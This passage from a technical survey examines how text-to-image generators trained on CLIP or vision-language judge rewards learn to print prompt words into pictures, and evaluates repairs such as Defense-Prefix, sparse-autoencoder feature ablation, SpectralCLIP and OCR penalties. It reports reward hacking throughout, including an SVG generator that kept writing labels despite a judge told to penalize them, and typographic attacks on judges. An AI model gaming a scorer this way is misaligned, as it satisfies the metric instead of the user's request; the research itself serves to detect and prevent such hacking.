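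Wrong compositions can also come from the generator itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that some generators use CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt, and that these generators struggle with relations. If a generator can't distinguish the two prompts about the cube and the sphere, it would be hard to train it to draw them differently, even with a perfect reward. A wrong picture is evidence of reward hacking only if tuning made such pictures more common while the score rose.

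### From missing relations to written words

CLIP's insensitivity to composition could also make writing out the prompt a more effective way to raise the reward, relative to drawing the scene. A drawing of a red cube left of a blue sphere could score higher than the written words because it shows both the objects and their arrangement. But CLIP also responds to written names, so the words can get part of the reward for showing the objects. If the score barely depends on arrangement, the drawing gets little extra reward for that either.

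The SVG model couldn't print its prompts because text tags were banned, so its composition scores can't show whether it would have printed them if allowed.

Rewarding written words and ignoring relations between objects are separate weaknesses. Removing a scorer's ability to recognize text would stop it from rewarding written names, but it wouldn't fix composition. Fixing composition wouldn't necessarily stop generators from writing words in images, because a scorer that always judged relations correctly could still match a printed caption with the prompt and give the picture a high score.

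None of these studies tests whether CLIP's weakness at judging composition makes generators more likely to write words in their images. A direct test would score correct and swapped pictures of the same objects without text, with the prompt written on them, and with the prompt's words written on them in scrambled order. If scrambled words raised the score as much as the original prompt did, the scorer would be treating the writing as a list of concepts. Researchers could then check whether this affects training by tuning one copy of a generator on CLIP and another on a version that judges composition better, such as NegCLIP, and counting how often each copy writes words from its prompts.

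## Can the scorer ignore writing without losing text the prompt requests?

Researchers can make CLIP much less sensitive to writing, but their repairs don't distinguish writing the prompt requests from other writing. Most of the repairs also haven't been tested in the way that matters most for a reward.

The usual test checks whether the repaired CLIP correctly classifies fixed attack images, such as a photo of a dog with the word "mouse" on it. The more relevant test lets a generator optimize the repaired score and then checks its pictures for writing. A repair can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a repair raises the dog photo's cosine similarity with "a dog" from 0.27 to 0.29 and lowers its similarity with "a mouse" from 0.29 to 0.28 (invented numbers). CLIP now classifies the photo correctly, but a generator asked for a mouse would still get a reward of 0.28 for this picture,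 only 0.01 less than before.

### Adding a learned word to the caption

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) altered the caption and left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. They put an invented word, [DP], before the category name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP converts each word to a vector before the text encoder processes the caption, and training adjusts only the vector for [DP].

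The training data pairs photos from ImageNet-100 with copies that have a wrong category name written on them. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss is low when CLIP, using captions with the prefix, recognizes the object in the altered copy. The identity loss is low when captions with and without the prefix give similar probabilities for the original photo. The identity loss keeps the prefix from changing what the category names mean. Without it, average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

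The table compares the prefix with two earlier repairs on ViT-B/32. PAINT fine-tunes the image encoder on attack images and then blends its weights with the original ones. The first two result columns are averages over ten datasets, and the last is an average over three sets of photos with real labels.

| Method | Ordinary images | Wrong words added by computer | Photos with real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
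| CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| "Forget to spell" projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The prefix did best on real labels and reduced accuracy on ordinary images the least, but it recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to computer-added words. Hufe and colleagues later trained a prefix for the larger OpenCLIP ViT-L. It raised accuracy on the three sets of real labels by 8, 10 and 32 percentage points.

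Azuma and Matsui also used the prefix in VQGAN+CLIP. With ordinary captions, the pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained those words. Adding the prefix turned the words into nonsense strings, but the pictures still showed the concepts. They conclude that the prefix preserves a word's meaning but destroys information about its spelling.

These are a few example pictures without a count, and they still contain lettering. An OCR check that searched only for prompt words would pass all of them, even though a person would still see unwanted writing.

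Prompts for generators also tend to be longer than "a photo of a dog". Putting the prefix at the start of the caption worked almost as well as putting it before the category name, with 63.1% accuracy on real labels. But the test captions named only one object, so the result doesn't show whether one prefix would work for a prompt that names several.

### Switching off text features in the image encoder

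A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of features from a large dictionary. Only a small share of the features are active at a time, and each one tends to have a clearer meaning than a single neuron. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained such networks on ViT-B/32. They approximate a vector x of 768 numbers as

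$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{49{,}152} f_j\,n_j$$

where n_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is its strength in this image, and b is a constant vector.

Joseph and colleagues looked for the features that carry text by comparing each feature's average strength on ImageNet-100 photos with and without a wrong word added. They selected the features whose average rose by more than 1, then added any others that pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.2). This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

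This repair changes only the image encoder and Defense-Prefix changes only the caption, so the two can be combined. The table gives accuracy on the same three sets of real labels.

| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 photos) | PAINT's photos (110) | Materzyńska and colleagues' photos (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Text features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
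| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The two repairs perform about equally well. Combining them gives a clear improvement only on the last set, where it classifies about nine more photos correctly than the prefix alone. On PAINT's set, one percentage point is about one photo. The starting accuracies are much higher than those Azuma and Matsui report (47% on RTA-100, for example), so gains from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

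All of these tests use fixed images. Joseph and colleagues chose the 495 features by their response to computer-added words, and the other 48,657 remain active. A generator that optimizes the repaired score could produce lettering that raises the score through these remaining features.

### Filtering out patterns of a certain size

*SpectralCLIP* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) presents a repair for style transfer, which repaints a photo in a style described by a text. It builds on CLIPstyler, a program that trains on a CLIP score. When asked for "pop art", CLIPstyler wrote the word "pop" across the picture and added red lips and faces.

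ViT-B/32 represents a picture as one class token and 49 patch vectors. SpectralCLIP lines these up in a row of n = 50 and treats each entry of the vectors as a signal along the row. If x_i is the entry's value at position i, the strength of wave m in the signal is

$$f_m = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} x_i \cos\left[\frac{\pi m}{n}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Waves with a low m change slowly along the row, and waves with a high m change from one patch to the next. Xu and colleagues argue that repeated words and faces produce waves of particular lengths, so they set those waves to zero, rebuild the 50 vectors and use the new class token as the image embedding.

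Besides deleting information about text, the filter mixes patch vectors into the class token. Xu and colleagues removed waves 8 to 15 in their text-to-image test. By the formula, this makes the new class token about 0.72 times the old one plus a weighted mix of the patch vectors.

For style transfer, Xu and colleagues chose the waves by eye, trying three combinations on one photo for each style and keeping the best one. This is practical for a few styles, but not for a reward that has to score thousands of different prompts.

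The "learn to spell" projection measures the writing by giving a higher score to pictures that contain the words of the text. SpectralCLIP lowered this score for all four styles tested, from 0.571 to 0.360 for "outsider art" but only from 0.482 to 0.441 for "cartoon". The ordinary CLIP scores fell too, so part of the drop may come from a weaker match with the style.

Thirty people also compared the results and were asked which version had the fewest artifacts. They chose SpectralCLIP 74% of the time, plain CLIP 19% and the "forget to spell" projection 6%. The question covered unwanted faces as well as words, so the answers don't measure writing alone. Xu and colleagues note that "forget to spell" reduced the words but left the other artifacts.

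In the VQGAN+CLIP examples shown, the filter largely removed the written words. The pictures still matched their prompts, except for the nonsense prompt "irmin". Xu and colleagues don't report a count for this test.

### Which repairs have faced a generator?

| Repair | Fixed attack images | Generator optimizing the repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| "Forget to spell" projection | More accurate | OCR detections close to zero over 2,000 pictures |
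| Defense-Prefix | More accurate | A few examples, with nonsense strings |
| SpectralCLIP | No result reported | Examples, a spelling score and a user study |
| Sparse autoencoder | More accurate | No test reported |
| Dyslexify | More accurate | No test reported |
| Training CLIP without images of text | Lower scores for bare words | No test reported |

Researchers have counted the writing in generated images only for the "forget to spell" projection. The three generator tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used VQGAN+CLIP or CLIPstyler. No published experiment appears to have tuned a modern diffusion model on one of these repaired scorers and counted the words in its images.

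The closest recent work is *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which changes the scorer during training. Its method, Adv-GRPO, tunes Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore while updating the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. The updates use pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image, as examples of good pictures. If stray words were common in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures but rare in these references, the scorer could learn to give pictures with stray words lower scores.

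Human raters preferred the quality and look of Adv-GRPO's pictures to the original model's. Ordinary tuning on PickScore improved the look but lowered the quality. These ratings suggest that updating the scorer reduces reward hacking in general, but they don't show whether prompt words appeared in the pictures less often.

Two other recent methods do not change how the scorer responds to text. RSA-FT requires a reward to remain high after small changes to the picture, and the reward for a large, legible word easily does. The precise teacher in StepX-OPD reduced writing in images generated from slogan prompts by changing how the student model learns.

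### A sign that has to say OPEN

Removing all of the scorer's sensitivity to writing would cause a problem when the prompt asks for writing, as in "a shop sign reading OPEN". The table gives invented scores for four pictures under that prompt.

| Picture | Ordinary CLIP | Text-blind scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A shop sign reading OPEN | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A shop sign reading CLOSED | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| A blank shop sign | 0.28 | 0.27 |
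| The whole prompt printed on a white canvas | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Ordinary CLIP ranks the three signs correctly but gives the printed prompt the highest score. The text-blind scorer gives the printed prompt a low score but doesn't distinguish between the signs. If a generator produced only the three signs, GRPO with the text-blind scorer would have only noise in the scores to learn from.

Real repairs fall between these extremes. Dyslexify, for example, lowered word-recognition accuracy by about 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of options. Rules for drawing code have a similar drawback. The filter used by Rodriguez and colleagues removes text elements before rendering, so a correct sign whose words were drawn with a text element would reach the scorer blank.

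Developers could split the task, using a scorer that ignores writing to check for "a shop sign" and an OCR reward to check for "OPEN". But a picture with a blank sign and the word OPEN floating in the sky would satisfy both, because neither checks that the word is on the sign. This is another case of the attribute binding problem.

### Penalizing only the words nobody requested

Another option is to keep ordinary CLIP and subtract a penalty when OCR finds prompt words that the prompt didn't ask to see. Let P be the prompt's main words, Q the words it asks the picture to display, and W the words that OCR finds. With a penalty of 0.10, the reward is

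$$R = \cos(\text{image},\text{prompt}) - 0.10 \times [\,W \text{ contains a word in } P \text{ but not in } Q\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For the shop sign, P is {shop, sign, open} and Q is {open}. The correct sign keeps its 0.33, while the printed prompt falls from 0.34 to 0.24 because it also contains "shop" and "sign". The penalty therefore puts all four pictures in a sensible order.

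The penalty can also lower a good picture's score. Suppose the generator draws a sign that says "COFFEE SHOP" with "OPEN" below it. Many users would accept this, but "shop" is in P and not in Q. If ordinary CLIP gives the picture 0.33, the penalty lowers it to 0.23, below the blank sign's score. Training would then favour a blank sign over this one.

The penalty also misses words that the OCR software can't read. Suppose the generator writes "SIGN" across the sky in warped letters, which raises the CLIP score by 0.03, about as much as text adds to the average web image that contains it. If the software detects the word with probability q, the average gain is

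0.03 − 0.10q

This is positive whenever q is below 0.3, so optimization would favour lettering that CLIP can read and the OCR software usually can't. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, but false positives would then do more harm.

Blurring the unrequested words before scoring would be gentler. The coffee shop's sign would lose only the part of its score that "SHOP" had added. In tests by Hufe and colleagues, blurring all detected text changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photos by no more than 0.3 percentage points. But blurring would miss the same warped letters, and it would remove the reward for stray words without discouraging them.

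An experiment by Ran and colleagues shows what can happen when a penalty is too small. In a variant of their SVG reward called Rubric-S, they replaced the judge's usual six criteria with five stricter ones about structure and detail, whose weights add up to 24, and added a text penalty with a weight of 2:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k s_k - 2\,s_{\text{text}}}{24}$$

Each s is a rating from 0 to 1. The penalty can lower the score by at most 2/24, or 0.083. Four of the criteria have a weight of 5, so a written label raises the score even after the full penalty if it raises the rating on any one of them by more than 0.4. For example, if a label raises the rating for readability from 0.3 to 0.8, the drawing gains 2.5/24 and loses at most 2/24.

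During training, the generator increasingly wrote words from the prompt into its drawings despite the penalty. Ran and colleagues attribute this to the narrower criteria, which left out style. They report no count of the words. They also report only one penalty weight, so a larger penalty might have worked. But this penalty makes no exception for requested text, so increasing it would also discourage the correct OPEN sign.

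### Would a judge that answers questions do better?

A judge that answers questions about a picture can be asked separately whether there is a sign, what it says and whether any other text appears, but tests show that such judges don't reliably resist written words. All the judges Hwang and colleagues tested gave higher average ratings to pictures with the instruction printed on them. Combining several visual tricks strengthened the effect, and the judges remained vulnerable when they compared two pictures instead of rating one. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, used CLIP to choose misleading words for each image and found that this approach also worked against InstructBLIP, a question-answering model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for these judges, tests for the problem by writing the query or its keywords on the image. The Rubric-S generator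 learned to write labels with such a judge as its only source of reward, even though the judge had explicit instructions to penalize them.
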